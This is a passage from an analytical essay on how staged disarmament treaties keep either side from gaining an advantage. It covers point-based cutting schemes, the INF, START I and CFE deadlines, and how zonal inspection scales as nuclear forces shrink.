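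Salter's small steps limit this damage. With a one-point cut, B could take only a fifth of the radars in the first round, and A could then give the rest a much higher value. Peter Lewis, who extended Salter's scheme, had each country divide its forces into packages. If A put each radar in a package with its missiles, B would have to take both or neither.

Governments could also lie about how much they value each weapon. If A guesses that B wants its missiles, it can claim to value them at 85 points and its tanks at 15. B still chooses missiles, but a ten-point cut now removes only 12 per cent of them instead of 14. By A's true values, its loss falls from 10 per cent to about 8. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (2015) notes the same weakness in a related method for dividing property, in which both parties also spread 100 points over a list.

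Salter's answer was that a false value may backfire. If A claims 95 points for its missiles, that leaves only five for its tanks, which B thinks are worth ten. B takes every tank and uses the other five points on missiles. By A's true values, it has lost 34 per cent of its strength. This risk is a good deterrent to wild exaggeration, but a government with good intelligence about its rival's fears could still gain from a moderate lie.

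Salter used a similar risk to control new weapons. A government could add a new missile if it declared the missile's value, but its rival could then remove weapons of the same total value, possibly including the new missile. To keep the missile, the owner would have to set its value high and lose more of its old weapons.

Large weapons cause a different problem, because a government cannot scrap a quarter of an aircraft carrier. *Fair division with divisible and indivisible items* (2016) gives an example in which two people divide their property fairly by splitting a retirement account, five sixths to one and a sixth to the other. Salter instead let each side carry small differences forward as credit. If a carrier is worth four points and the limit is one, B could save its points for four rounds and then take the carrier. But A would have a temporary advantage while B waited, which Principle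 5 forbids at any stage.

Hidden weapons are harder to deal with, since nobody can choose a weapon that is not on the list. Suppose A declares 100 missiles and hides 20. After ten rounds that each remove 10 per cent of the declared missiles, it has 35 declared missiles and all 20 hidden ones. The hidden share has risen from 17 to 36 per cent. Salter replied that each step would be too small to upset the balance, and that either side could stop if it suspected cheating. The slow pace would also give satellites and neutral inspectors time to work. This helps if the inspectors find something, but any stock they miss matters more with every round.

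### Whether the result is balanced

Suppose the two governments in the first example start with identical arsenals, make ten rounds of 10 per cent cuts and never change their minds about what a missile is worth. Both end up with all their tanks and 7 per cent of their missiles, so neither has gained an advantage. But each believes that it has kept 35 per cent of its strength and that the other has kept only 16 per cent.

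This makes it easier for both states to stay in the agreement, but it could also make both more confident of winning a war. The risk may be acceptable if the scrapped missiles were the ones best suited to a surprise attack. The government that scrapped them would probably change the values it assigns to its weapons well before the tenth round, since its last few missiles might be its only deterrent.

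Revaluation alone cannot protect a small force. In the earlier example, B had 200 missiles and needed 160 to deter an attack. If missiles are all it has, three 10 per cent cuts would leave it with 146. Lewis proposed excluding each country's minimum force from the bargaining. A would then bargain over its 840 surplus missiles and B over its 40, and a 10 per cent cut would take 84 from A and four from B. He left the method of calculating the minimum to further research, and each government would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

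Lewis also wanted many countries to take part. With 100 participants, each would divide its forces into 10,000 packages, and every other participant would choose one to scrap, cutting that country's forces by about 1 per cent. If two countries wanted the same package, they would choose in turn and rotate the order between rounds. He allowed a group of allies to count as one participant. Otherwise, allies might choose each other's least useful packages, and a country with many friends would lose less than one with many enemies.

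Lewis also found the scheme politically attractive because generals who disagreed about a missile's value would argue with others in their own country, and a president they trusted could settle the matter. The British Foreign Office was less hopeful when the Prime Minister's office asked its opinion of Salter's ideas. In a reply that the Margaret Thatcher Foundation dates to 16 January 1984, it called the approach ingenious but saw a gap between its "mathematical exactness" and "the political realities".

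Secrecy was one of those realities. In Vienna the East had refused to say how many men were in each of its divisions. Salter's scheme would have required the Soviet Union to list every nuclear weapon it owned and tell the United States how much it valued each one.

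## Setting the order and length of the stages

Two governments that agree on the size of their cuts can still upset the balance by making them at different times. Suppose A and B each have 1,000 missiles and must come down to 500 within five years. If A destroys its 500 in the first year and B waits until the last month, B has twice as many missiles as A for almost four years, although neither has broken the agreement. Principle 5 forbids an advantage at any stage, so a drafter has to set dates as well as numbers.

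Starting in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties that did this for a few kinds of weapon. They never returned to a single treaty on general and complete disarmament, although the General Assembly kept repeating the rule they had written for such a treaty.

### Later versions of the rule

The UN General Assembly held its first special session on disarmament in 1978. The *Final Document of the Tenth Special Session of the General Assembly* acknowledges that nobody had negotiated on general and complete disarmament for more than a decade. Paragraph 29, which repeats Principle 5 with some changes, calls for states to adopt disarmament measures in an "equitable and balanced manner", so that no state or group of states obtains "advantages over others at any stage". The objective at each stage should be "undiminished security" at the lowest possible level of arms and forces.

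The 1961 principle applied to the stages of one large treaty, while the new version applies to any disarmament measure. The new version also omits the word "military", so a government could object to a measure that gave its rival a commercial or diplomatic advantage.

The change from equal security to undiminished security matters more. In an earlier example, a country needed 160 missiles to be sure that enough would survive an attack. Suppose A has 1,000 and B has 100, so only A can deter an attack. A schedule that leaves B with 100 does not diminish its security, because B was already in danger. Equal security would require making B safe too. B could protect its missiles better or build 60 more, though it would be odd for a disarmament treaty to allow a country to build missiles.

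The Final Document also rejects a "precarious balance of deterrence" as a basis for lasting peace, yet it requires balance at every stage of disarmament. These positions are compatible if the balance is only temporary, but the document gives no way to measure balance. Japan's drafting proposal for the same session, preserved by the United Nations, came a little closer to a measure by calling for "approximate equality and parity" in Europe, which allowed a tolerance that Principle 5 lacks.

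In the summer of 1982, delegates to a second special session tried to turn these principles into a comprehensive programme. Alfonso García Robles of Mexico chaired the working group, whose draft appears in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee of the Twelfth Special Session* (1982). The delegates kept the 1978 sentence about advantages almost word for word and put the additions they disputed in square brackets. One addition, which resembles the Western argument against the Soviet plan of 1962, would have required negotiators to take account of both nuclear and conventional arms, to avoid "destabilizing effects". Another called for "equality and equal security" between parties of roughly equal strength, a phrase that Soviet diplomats had long favoured.

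The delegates agreed that no state should gain an advantage, but they did not agree on how to apply the rule. The draft's introduction already stated that every participating state had approved the programme by consensus, but the delegates ended the session without adopting it.

The idea survives in a weaker form under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which commits its members to negotiate on disarmament and bars most of them from having nuclear weapons. Lawrence Weiler, one of the treaty's American negotiators, said in an interview that the wording of the promise to negotiate left some "squidgy room" (Kimball and Atlas, 2017, *Lawrence Weiler*). In a 2010 action plan, the treaty's five nuclear-armed members committed to faster progress on disarmament in a way that promotes "undiminished and increased security". That commitment does not mention stages or advantages. None of the texts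 from 1961 to 2010 defines a military advantage.

### Three treaties and their deadlines

The treaties that governments carried out contain less about the principle and much more about dates. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START I covered the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, and the CFE treaty covered conventional weapons in Europe.

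All three treaties used interim limits, which a party must meet by a deadline before the final one. The table lists the main limits and their deadlines, counted from each treaty's entry into force.

| Treaty | Deadline | What each party must have done |
|---|---|---|
| INF | 29 months | Cut its intermediate-range missiles to 200 warheads' worth, with no more than 180 on deployed missiles |
| INF | 36 months | Eliminated all of them |
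| START I | 36 months | Cut to 2,100 delivery vehicles and 9,150 warheads, with no more than 8,050 on ballistic missiles |
| START I | 60 months | Cut to 1,900 delivery vehicles and 7,950 warheads, with no more than 6,750 on ballistic missiles |
| START I | 84 months | Cut to 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads, with no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles |
| CFE | 16 months | Made 25 per cent of its required cut in each kind of weapon |
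| CFE | 28 months | Made 60 per cent |
| CFE | 40 months | Made the whole cut |

### The INF Treaty

According to the *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, a history of the agreement, the Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 of these missiles and the United States eliminated 846. Both ended with none, but the Soviet Union had to give up 1,000 more.

Negotiators had considered equal limits above zero before they agreed to abolish the missiles. In November 1985 the United States proposed a ceiling of 140 launchers in Europe for each side, according to a Heritage Foundation paper from May 1986. At their meeting in Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on a limit of 100 warheads each worldwide, with none in Europe, according to a State Department history held by the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The final treaty used an equal limit only as an intermediate step toward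 zero.

The treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987) states this limit in warheads. Each Soviet SS-20 missile counted as three warheads and each American missile as one, so at 29 months the Soviet Union could keep 66 SS-20s and the United States 200 missiles. The United States would have had about three times as many missiles, but the two countries would have had almost exactly the same number of warheads.

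Under another clause, ballistic missiles could not make up a larger share of a country's remaining intermediate-range missiles than they had on 1 November 1987. Suppose the United States had 200 ballistic missiles and 400 cruise missiles, which are much slower. If it kept 200 missiles at the interim deadline, no more than 66 could be ballistic. Without the clause, it could have scrapped only cruise missiles and kept all 200 ballistic missiles, the fast ones that the Soviet Union feared most. The rule applied to both countries, but in practice it restricted only the United States, because all the existing Soviet types were ballistic.

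The treaty set a faster schedule for the shorter-range missiles, which could fly 500 to 1,000 kilometres. Each side had 90 days to move its deployed missiles and all its launchers to elimination sites, and 18 months to destroy them. The missiles and launchers had to go to separate sites at least 1,000 kilometres apart. After the first three months, neither side could easily use these weapons again, even though most might still be intact.

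Both countries had to start reducing their longer-range missiles as soon as the treaty came into force and continue throughout each stage. But the treaty set no numerical target before the 29th month, so one side could have moved much faster than the other for over two years. In the last seven months, a country that destroyed its missiles early could have faced a rival with up to 200 warheads for these missiles.

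This risk was small mainly because both countries had so many other nuclear weapons that the schedule did not cover. In September 1990 each had more than 10,000 long-range warheads under the START I counting rules, so 200 extra warheads were less than 2 per cent of either side's total. In the final stage of a treaty that abolished every nuclear weapon, states would have no other nuclear weapons to offset such an advantage.

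### START I

START I left each side with thousands of warheads, so its interim limits had to manage a long reduction of two large forces. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* gives the starting totals for September 1990. The United States had 2,246 delivery vehicles and 8,210 warheads on ballistic missiles, while the Soviet Union had 2,500 delivery vehicles and 9,416 warheads on ballistic missiles.

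The ceilings in the US State Department's *START Treaty* required the side with more weapons to close the whole gap in the first three years. The cuts below assume that both countries kept as many weapons as the treaty allowed.

| Reduction due | United States, delivery vehicles | Soviet Union, delivery vehicles | United States, missile warheads | Soviet Union, missile warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
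| By 36 months | 146 | 400 | 160 | 1,366 |
| By 60 months | 200 | 200 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| By 84 months | 300 | 300 | 1,850 | 1,850 |

A Soviet critic could have complained that under START I his country had to give up more than eight times as many missile warheads as the United States in the first stage. An American could have replied that the Soviet Union started with more and that the two sides would make identical cuts afterwards. This is the old dispute over whether to keep the existing ratio or move to equal levels, and START I required equal levels within three years.

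The Americans were most worried about the heavy Soviet missiles, each of which counted as ten warheads. The treaty halved their number from 308 to 154 but set no interim limit for them. Instead, the two delegations exchanged letters on 30 July 1991 that required the Soviet Union to eliminate at least 22 heavy launchers a year, enough to eliminate the required 154 in seven years. The wording left some doubt about whether the promise was legally binding, so the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, confirmed the next day that it was.

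The treaty set no interim limit on throw-weight, though the yearly elimination of heavy missiles reduced the Soviet total along the way. That total was 6,626 tonnes, 2.8 times the American one, and did not have to fall to 3,600 until the end of the seventh year. Even then, the Soviet Union could have had about 1.5 times as much as the United States unless the Americans built larger missiles.

New weapons built between deadlines could also have upset the balance. START I therefore counted a land-based missile when it first left the factory and a new silo no later than 12 months after digging began, so a country could not build silos during one stage and leave them uncounted until the next. If a country cut the number of warheads on a missile by more than two, it also had to destroy the platform that held the warheads, so that it could not quickly restore the old number.

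### Sharing the work in Europe

The CFE treaty set the same final ceiling for both alliances, but its interim deadlines required each state to complete a share of its own cuts. Whether interim limits are set as ceilings or shares affects how quickly a lead disappears. Suppose one alliance has 40,000 tanks, the other has 22,000, and both must come down to 20,000.

| Deadline | Larger force | Smaller force | Ratio |
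|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40,000 | 22,000 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 16 months | 35,000 | 21,500 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 28 months | 28,000 | 20,800 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 40 months | 20,000 | 20,000 | 1 to 1 |

If the treaty had used a START-style ceiling of 22,000 for the first deadline, the larger side would have had to scrap 18,000 tanks before the smaller side scrapped any. With shares, both sides start and finish together. But the weaker side stays at a disadvantage for longer, and may feel that it is disarming while its rival is still ahead.

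The two methods produced a similar pace overall. Under START I, the United States had to make 31 per cent of its total cut in warheads by the first deadline and 57 per cent by the next, close to the 25 and 60 per cent required by the CFE treaty.

The Soviet Union had wanted both sides to start reductions at the same time. When American and Soviet experts met in Moscow in September 1988, Soviet military advisers said that removing one side's surplus should not be a separate step before mutual reductions. One official proposed a first step that would remove the surpluses and make substantial cuts on both sides. Both sides would then reduce to about half their current levels, and finally to a point where neither could mount much of an attack.

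By the time the CFE treaty came into force in 1992, the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved. The treaty's limits still applied to the old groups of states, but several members of the Eastern group no longer intended to fight beside Russia.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 gave states ten years from its entry into force to destroy their most dangerous chemical weapons, with 1 per cent due after three years, 20 per cent after five and 45 per cent after seven. Each percentage applied to a state's own stockpile, so the gap in tonnes between large and small stockpiles would shrink at each deadline.

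### How long a stage should be

The START I figures also show how much an interim ceiling protects a state that cuts early. Suppose the Soviet Union made each cut in warheads early and the United States waited until each deadline. In the first stage, the Soviet Union would have 9,150 warheads and the United States 10,563, an American lead of 15 per cent. The lead would again be 15 per cent in the next stage but 33 per cent in the last, because the cut from 7,950 to 6,000 is proportionally much larger.

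If there had been only a final deadline, the Soviet Union could have gone down to 6,000 while the United States still had 10,563, a 76 per cent lead. The interim ceilings cut the largest possible lead by more than half, as long as the side that moved early went no further than the next ceiling required.

A drafter can keep the lead as small as possible by making each cut the same percentage of the remaining weapons. If a force falls from *F* to *G* in *n* such steps, the side that waits will have at most (*F*/*G*)^(1/*n*) times as many weapons as the side that cuts early. For START I, three steps would give a largest lead of 21 per cent, with interim ceilings of about 8,750 and 7,250. Seven yearly steps would reduce the largest lead to about 8 per cent.

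START I left the largest cuts until last. This gave both governments time to learn how to destroy missiles and inspect each other's bases before they had to give up very much. That benefit was probably worth a somewhat larger risk near the end. More steps would also have meant more deadlines to check and argue about.

The formula fails when the final level is zero. Any number of weapons is infinitely more than none, so the last step always gives the side that waits an unlimited relative lead. Shorter steps can make the final holding small, but they cannot remove that lead. The risk to the side that has already disarmed then depends on how much harm the last few weapons could do and whether anything else protects it.

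The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 strategic warheads each but set no intermediate stages. Its only deadline was 31 December 2012, the day the treaty itself would expire. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, the United States wanted to reduce "at its own pace" and to be able to put warheads back if conditions changed. If both countries had started with 6,000 warheads and one had gone down to 2,200 in the first year, the other could legally have kept 2.7 times as many for almost a decade. The two governments accepted this because they were no longer so afraid of each other, but the treaty did not meet Principle 5.

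### Which weapons go first

Removing the most feared weapons first makes both sides safer early on, but the weapon one side fears most is often the one its rival relies on most. START II, signed in 1993 but never carried out, was meant to address both sides' fears together. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, its limits for the end of the first stage were 650 warheads on heavy land-based missiles and 2,160 on submarine missiles. Only Russia had the heavy missiles, and the United States had the stronger submarine force, so each side would have seen some progress on what worried it before the final stage.

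Cuts are harder to time when each side gives up a different kind of weapon. The Soviet Union had offered to cut 20,000 tanks if the West cut 1,400 strike aircraft. At the Moscow meeting of 1988, an American asked whether both sides could make these cuts in a single step, and a Soviet adviser replied, "Sure, why not."

One side may gain a temporary advantage if the two sides' cuts take different lengths of time. Suppose NATO has to destroy 1,400 aircraft and can destroy 100 a month, while the Soviet Union has to destroy 20,000 tanks and can destroy 500 a month. NATO would finish in 14 months and the Soviet Union in 40. When NATO had given up all its surplus aircraft, the Soviet Union would still have thousands of tanks to destroy and would need more than two years to finish. The two could avoid this by destroying 35 aircraft and 500 tanks each month.

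This makes the exchange as slow as its slowest part. The INF Treaty's rule for shorter-range missiles suggests a faster way, since governments can usually take weapons out of service sooner than they can destroy them. In the first few months, the Soviet Union could park the tanks far from their crews and ammunition, and NATO could do the same with its aircraft. Neither side would then gain much if destruction ran late. But stored tanks can return to service, so the arrangement works only if someone monitors the depots.

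### How well the treaties met the test

These treaties changed the ratio between the two sides' weapons, so they fail the strictest reading of Principle 5. Under START I, the Soviet Union had to cut its delivery vehicles by 36 per cent and its throw-weight by 46 per cent, while the United States had to cut its delivery vehicles by 29 per cent and its throw-weight not at all. The United States made the larger cut only in total warheads, 43 per cent against 42. The side that was ahead accepted these terms in return for an agreed end point at which its rival would have no more than it did.

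The treaties follow the principle much more closely if an advantage means being able to attack a rival that can no longer retaliate. Neither country came close to losing its second-strike force at any deadline, because both kept thousands of long-range warheads throughout. This also makes the treaties a weaker test of the principle. The hardest part of general and complete disarmament comes when forces are small, and none of the nuclear treaties reduced the forces the two countries relied on most to that level.

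The treaties also left out many weapons that might have upset the balance. The United States refused to let START I limit its aircraft in Europe or on carriers. The two governments dealt with the Soviet Backfire bomber and nuclear cruise missiles on ships in separate declarations, which were politically binding but not part of the treaty. Thirty-seven Soviet naval aircraft of a type related to a heavy bomber were left outside the limits because the Soviet Union gave an assurance that they had only maritime tasks. A treaty on general and complete disarmament would have had to include all of these weapons in its schedule.

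Weiler told Kimball and Atlas that later agreements had covered much of the first stage of the old three-stage plans. The figures partly support him. The American outline of 1962 called for a 30 per cent cut in delivery vehicles, and START I required cuts of 29 per cent from the United States and 36 per cent from the Soviet Union. But the outline allowed three years for this cut and for equal cuts in tanks, artillery and warships. The actual reductions came three decades later, in separate treaties, one of which, the INF Treaty, lapsed in August 2019 (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019).

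### Russia, China and the end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same and took no steps that upset the existing balance of deterrence. He mentioned American plans to put missile interceptors in space as a particular concern.

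Putin's condition uses the existing balance as the baseline for judging advantage. This is close to the Western position of the 1960s, which Klusak rejected on behalf of the Eastern side in 1964. The condition also shows why a limit on warheads may not satisfy Principle 5. If the United States could shoot down most of the missiles that survived an attack on Russia, it would gain an advantage even if both sides had the same number of warheads.

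China gives a different reason for staying out of nuclear reductions. In August 2025 its foreign ministry said it was neither reasonable nor realistic to expect China to join talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are far larger. Under a similar principle, bracketed as disputed in the 1982 draft programme, the states with the largest arsenals would reduce first, and the others would join after those states had "substantially reduced their armaments".

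New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads each, while outside estimates in 2025 gave China about 600 in total, most of them not deployed. If all three cut those numbers by 35 per cent, the United States and Russia would have about 1,000 each and China 390. China could object that this preserved the American and Russian lead. If the three instead agreed on a common ceiling of 1,000, China could add 400 warheads while the others gave up 550 each.

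The United States also has to consider Russia and China together, since Principle 5 covers groups of states. With a ceiling of 1,000 warheads each, it could face 2,000. That would give Russia and China an advantage only if they would fight as allies, and they would probably deny that they are a group. Russia can make the same calculation about the United States, Britain and France.

An interim ceiling could address part of this. China would hold its force at 600 while the United States and Russia reduced theirs to an agreed level, and then all three would reduce together. This would respect China's argument without letting it build up during the first stage. However, the 1982 text did not define "substantially", and China has not named a level at which it would join, so the United States and Russia cannot work out how long they would be reducing alone.

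## Matching inspection to each stage and deciding when to move on

A ceiling of 1,000 warheads protects a state only if it can verify that its rivals do not have 1,300. This requires inspections, which can change the military balance before anyone destroys a weapon.

Suppose A has 1,000 missiles and knows where 50 of B's 200 are. If A attacked, it could destroy nearly all of those 50, but the other 150 would survive. If inspectors first reported the position of every missile B has, A could aim five missiles at each of the 200, as in the earlier example, and only about six would survive. The inspection would therefore deprive B of almost its entire second-strike force without reducing its number of missiles.

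A, whose forces are mostly public already, faces a different risk. If it disarms without inspecting B, B can keep weapons A doesn't know about. A balanced schedule therefore has to treat access to B's territory as a concession by B, and time it as carefully as the weapons cuts.

The Soviet Union was close to B's position in 1961. On 21 September, the day after the joint statement, American intelligence estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. Soviet secrecy had hidden this weakness, and full inspection would have shown American planners how few targets they had to hit. American satellites were already revealing some of this, but Khrushchev still had a military reason to protect the secrecy that remained.

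### The dispute over retained weapons

McCloy and Dean advised Kennedy to drop a sentence from Principle 6. It would have required inspectors to check both that the agreed cuts took place and that the weapons a state retained at each stage did not exceed agreed levels. Without it, the text that Zorin and Stevenson sent to the General Assembly makes the extent of control depend on "the disarmament measures being carried out in each stage", which each government could interpret in its own way.

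McCloy and Zorin set out their positions in letters of 20 September. McCloy wrote that the missing sentence expressed a key part of the American position, and that he considered this part implicit in the whole statement. He argued that if a treaty limits a country to a certain number of weapons, inspectors need the power to make sure that it has no more. Zorin replied that his government supported effective control over disarmament but firmly opposed control over armaments. He thought that inspecting the forces states kept would amount to legalised espionage.

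McCloy's letter was part of the advice he and Dean had given Kennedy. They had argued that the United States could safely drop the sentence if it restated its position in a letter, in a memorandum for the United Nations and in its own disarmament plan. They also reported that the Soviet side was willing to leave the question for later, without prejudice to either position.

Zorin had made the same distinction throughout the talks. In June, according to the State Department, he feared that the Americans wanted isolated measures involving "control over armaments" instead of general and complete disarmament. On 14 September he told McCloy that control must be strict at every step, but that control beyond the disarmament measures became intelligence collection. According to the State Department's record of that meeting, McCloy acknowledged that inspection could cause problems for both countries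 but saw no good reason to give up verification.

According to the Wilson Center's record, Khrushchev had offered in July to allow inspectors at railway junctions, highways, ports and airfields, but not at missile bases. Monitoring at each stage would cover only that stage's measures. Once disarmament was complete, inspectors could go anywhere because, he reasoned, there would be no armies or weapons to spy on.

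Suppose a treaty requires a country to cut its missiles from 1,000 to 700. Under the Soviet approach, inspectors watch it destroy 300. If it really had 1,200 at the start, it still has 900 even though inspectors have certified the required cut, and the United States was right to see this danger. Under the American approach, inspectors also check that only 700 remain, so they must find those 700 and then search places where the country says it has none. The Soviet Union was right that this too was dangerous, because a rival could use the inspectors' reports to choose targets.

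### Why hidden weapons matter more as forces shrink

Fifty hidden missiles equal 5 per cent of a declared force of 1,000 and 50 per cent of a declared force of 100. The next table shows how this affects the other side's security. A and B declare equal forces, and A attacks with all its missiles, including any hidden ones. Each missile again destroys its target half the time.

| Missiles declared by each side | Fifty hidden missiles as a share | B's survivors if A is honest | B's survivors if A hides 50 |
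|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 per cent | 500 | 488 |
| 500 | 10 per cent | 250 | 238 |
| 100 | 50 per cent | 50 | 38 |
| 20 | 250 per cent | 10 | 2 |

If B needs 40 surviving missiles to deter an attack, A's cheating makes no practical difference when the limit is 1,000 or 500 missiles. At a limit of 100, it leaves B with just under 40 survivors, and at zero, A would be the only country with any missiles.

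B can protect itself by keeping a larger force. If B were certain that A had no hidden missiles, it would be safe with both sides at 80. If A might be hiding 50, both would have to stop at 105. Inspectors who could rule out a hidden stock of that size would therefore allow each side to give up another 25 missiles. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted every agreement to have a "fail safe" feature, so that one party's cheating would not endanger the others. Keeping extra weapons can provide this in the early stages, but not in the last, when nobody is allowed any.

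Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who became Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, drew a curve relating the amount of disarmament to the amount of inspection it needs. States with large forces need little inspection, because only a very large violation could endanger them. As their forces shrink, smaller violations become dangerous, so they need more inspection.

A calculation shows why the curve can become steep. Suppose B can tolerate a hidden stock of less than a tenth of A's declared force, and wants a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missile if the stock is a tenth or more. Assume also that A has scattered its hidden missiles at random, and that inspectors find every missile in the areas they search. If they search a share *f* of the country, the chance that they miss all *n* hidden missiles is about (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.1 gives *f* = 1 − 0.1^(1/*n*).

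| Declared missiles | Hidden stock that B must be able to detect | Share of the country to search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2 per cent |
| 500 | 50 | 5 per cent |
| 100 | 10 | 21 per cent |
| 10 | 1 | 90 per cent |

This suggested a compromise between McCloy and Zorin. Inspectors could check retained weapons from the beginning, as the Americans wanted, but only in a small part of the country until disarmament was well advanced. The Soviet Union could keep most of its secrecy while it still had most of its weapons.

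However, the calculation is too favourable to the inspectors. A government that expected random searches would put all its missiles in one place instead of scattering them, and hope that nobody looked there.

### Opening a country zone by zone

William Foster's panel tried to turn the idea into a procedure in the autumn of 1961. Under zonal inspection, a country opens to inspectors region by region as it disarms. The State Department's *The Foster Panel Plan for General and Complete Disarmament* summarises the plan's ninth revision, which had six stages, A to F. In Stage A the United States and the Soviet Union would only hand over bombers. Inspection would begin in Stage B, which would cover all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact and last two years.

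Before Stage B, every member would divide its territory into 12 zones and declare how many strategic missiles and aircraft of each type it had in each zone, but not their exact positions. NATO would then choose one zone in each Warsaw Pact country, and the Warsaw Pact would choose one in each NATO country. The host would have to reveal the positions of its strategic weapons in that zone and could not move them until the first inspection was over. Inspectors could go anywhere in the zone. The other alliance would choose a second zone after eight months and a third after 16, and every zone would stay open once inspectors had entered it.

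The procedure works because a country has to commit to a figure for every zone before it knows which zone its rival will choose. If it declares 80 missiles in a zone where it has 95, and the rival then chooses that zone, it cannot correct the figure or move the extra 15 without breaking the rules.

If a country hides weapons in only one zone, the chance that its rival opens that zone during Stage B is three in 12, or 25 per cent. If it spreads them over four zones, the chance that at least one is opened is about 75 per cent, because only 56 of the 220 ways to choose three zones out of 12 avoid all four. The chances rise further in later stages, as the table shows.

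| Stage | Limit on strategic missiles and aircraft | Zones open by the end | Chance if weapons are in one zone | Chance if they are in four zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1,000 for each alliance | 3 | 25 per cent | 75 per cent |
| C | 500 for each side | 6 | 50 per cent | 97 per cent |
| D | Further cuts | 9 | 75 per cent | 100 per cent |
| E | Further cuts | 12 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

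A government that wanted to cheat would use only one zone, so 25 per cent is the more useful figure for Stage B. In the first eight months, when one zone is open, the chance would be 8 per cent. These figures assume that the rival chooses zones at random, but it would probably use satellite photographs and spies to choose better. They also assume that inspectors find whatever is in a zone they enter.

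The chance of detecting hidden weapons is lowest in Stage B, but a hidden stock of 50 would then add only 5 per cent to an alliance's 1,000. To keep the weapons beyond Stage E, the cheating government would have to move them into a zone already opened to inspectors, who could return at any time, on the ground or by air. In Stage F, random inspections would replace the permanent ones.

The plan combined zone inspections with other checks. From the start of Stage B, each side would have inspectors at the other's key weapons factories in all 12 zones, with access to production records. If the records showed that a country had built 1,400 missiles but it had declared only 1,000, it would have to account for the other 400. In Stage C, each side would also see the other's military budget documents.

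The Soviet Union would still have to reveal a great deal, though much less than under full inspection. If its strategic weapons were spread evenly, it would reveal the positions of about a quarter of them in Stage B. It would also have to show foreigners its missile factories before making any large cuts.

The American outline of April 1962 used a looser version. According to the United Nations' *Outline of Basic Provisions of a Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament* (1962), the extent of inspection would depend on the amount of disarmament under way and on how much a violation could endanger the other parties. The outline suggested dividing each country into zones as one way to do this and left the number of zones to negotiation. Each country would make a new declaration for every zone at the start of each yearly step, and its whole territory would be open to inspection by the end of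 the third stage.

The outline also provided for the point when a few weapons would matter most. In the last six months of the second stage, states would register their remaining nuclear weapons and give each one a serial number, so that inspectors could later check that none was left. Registration would make it hard to keep a registered weapon, but it would not help inspectors find one that a government had never declared.

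### The Joint Chiefs' objections

The Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked the Foster plan's inspection system as much as its cuts. They called the sampling method untested and said that its designers had given little thought to the staff and supplies it would need. They objected mainly that the system departed from the American position that inspectors must verify retained forces at every stage. In Stage B, nobody would check the retained missiles in nine of the 12 zones.

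They also thought that a government would have its best chance to organise a secret arms programme early in the agreement, when the inspectors would be least effective. This is a good objection to Wiesner's reasoning. Fifty missiles hidden in Stage B may do no harm then, but their owner still has them when everyone else is down to 100. Factory inspectors would help against missiles built after the treaty began, but would be less help with older missiles if the government had falsified its past records.

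The Joint Chiefs found another gap in the rules for strategic weapons kept outside the territory of the two alliances. Each country would declare how many it kept there but would not have to name the host. The Soviet Union could therefore store extra missiles in China, where no inspector could go. China would in effect be a thirteenth zone that the West could never choose. The plan also exempted nuclear warheads from inspection, and the Joint Chiefs knew of no system that could reliably find hidden ones.

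But they warned that the system could become "a major invasion into national territories" if inspectors occupied every important factory, airfield, port and highway centre, and they doubted that Moscow would agree to it. These inspectors might still miss a missile in a forest, so a system could be too intrusive for the Soviet Union and too weak for the United States.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1962) softened their view slightly after the April outline. They again insisted on full verification of retained weapons and saw no evidence that zonal inspection, as then planned, would be good enough. But they accepted that it might work if a trained team "fully loyal to the side desiring this inspection" could reach any zone quickly and without obstruction. They did not trust an international organisation to do this, because international control bodies had failed in Korea, Vietnam and Laos.

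Inspectors loyal to their own government would probably be more determined to find violations. They would also be the most likely to pass military information to that government, which Khrushchev feared. An international team would reassure the inspected state more and the inspecting state less.

### Who decides that a stage is complete

Principle 4 allows the parties to begin a new stage only after a review and a decision, but it does not specify who decides. The wording became stricter during the summer of 1961. McCloy's first draft, in the State Department's telegram of 19 June, required only that the parties had agreed on any extra verification arrangements for the next stage. The final text requires those arrangements to be ready to operate, so a government could refuse to move on if they had been agreed but were not ready.

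The Joint Chiefs wanted the same rule for ending the production of nuclear material. They said an inspection system had to be installed and working before production stopped, and cited the recent moratorium on nuclear tests as a warning. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1958 without inspection, and the Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961.

The American outline let the Control Council of a new International Disarmament Organization decide when to move from one stage to the next. The major powers would have permanent seats on the council, and other states would take turns. During the last three months of the first stage, the council would check whether the parties had carried out all their obligations, whether preparations for the second stage were complete, and whether every militarily significant state had joined the treaty.

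Under the April version, any permanent member could declare that one of these conditions was missing and have the stage extended by up to three months. If it still objected then, the question would go to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could have used its veto to keep every party in the first stage.

On 8 August 1962 the United States amended the outline to replace this arrangement. The Control Council itself would decide whether to move on, by a two-thirds majority that had to include the United States and the Soviet Union, so either country alone could prevent a stage from ending. The council would vote again after any extension, but the amendment had no procedure for a second refusal.

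This gave the Soviet Union and the United States much more control over transitions between stages than over inspections. Either could block the next stage whatever the inspectors found, but under Principle 6 no state could veto an inspector's access to any place needed for verification.

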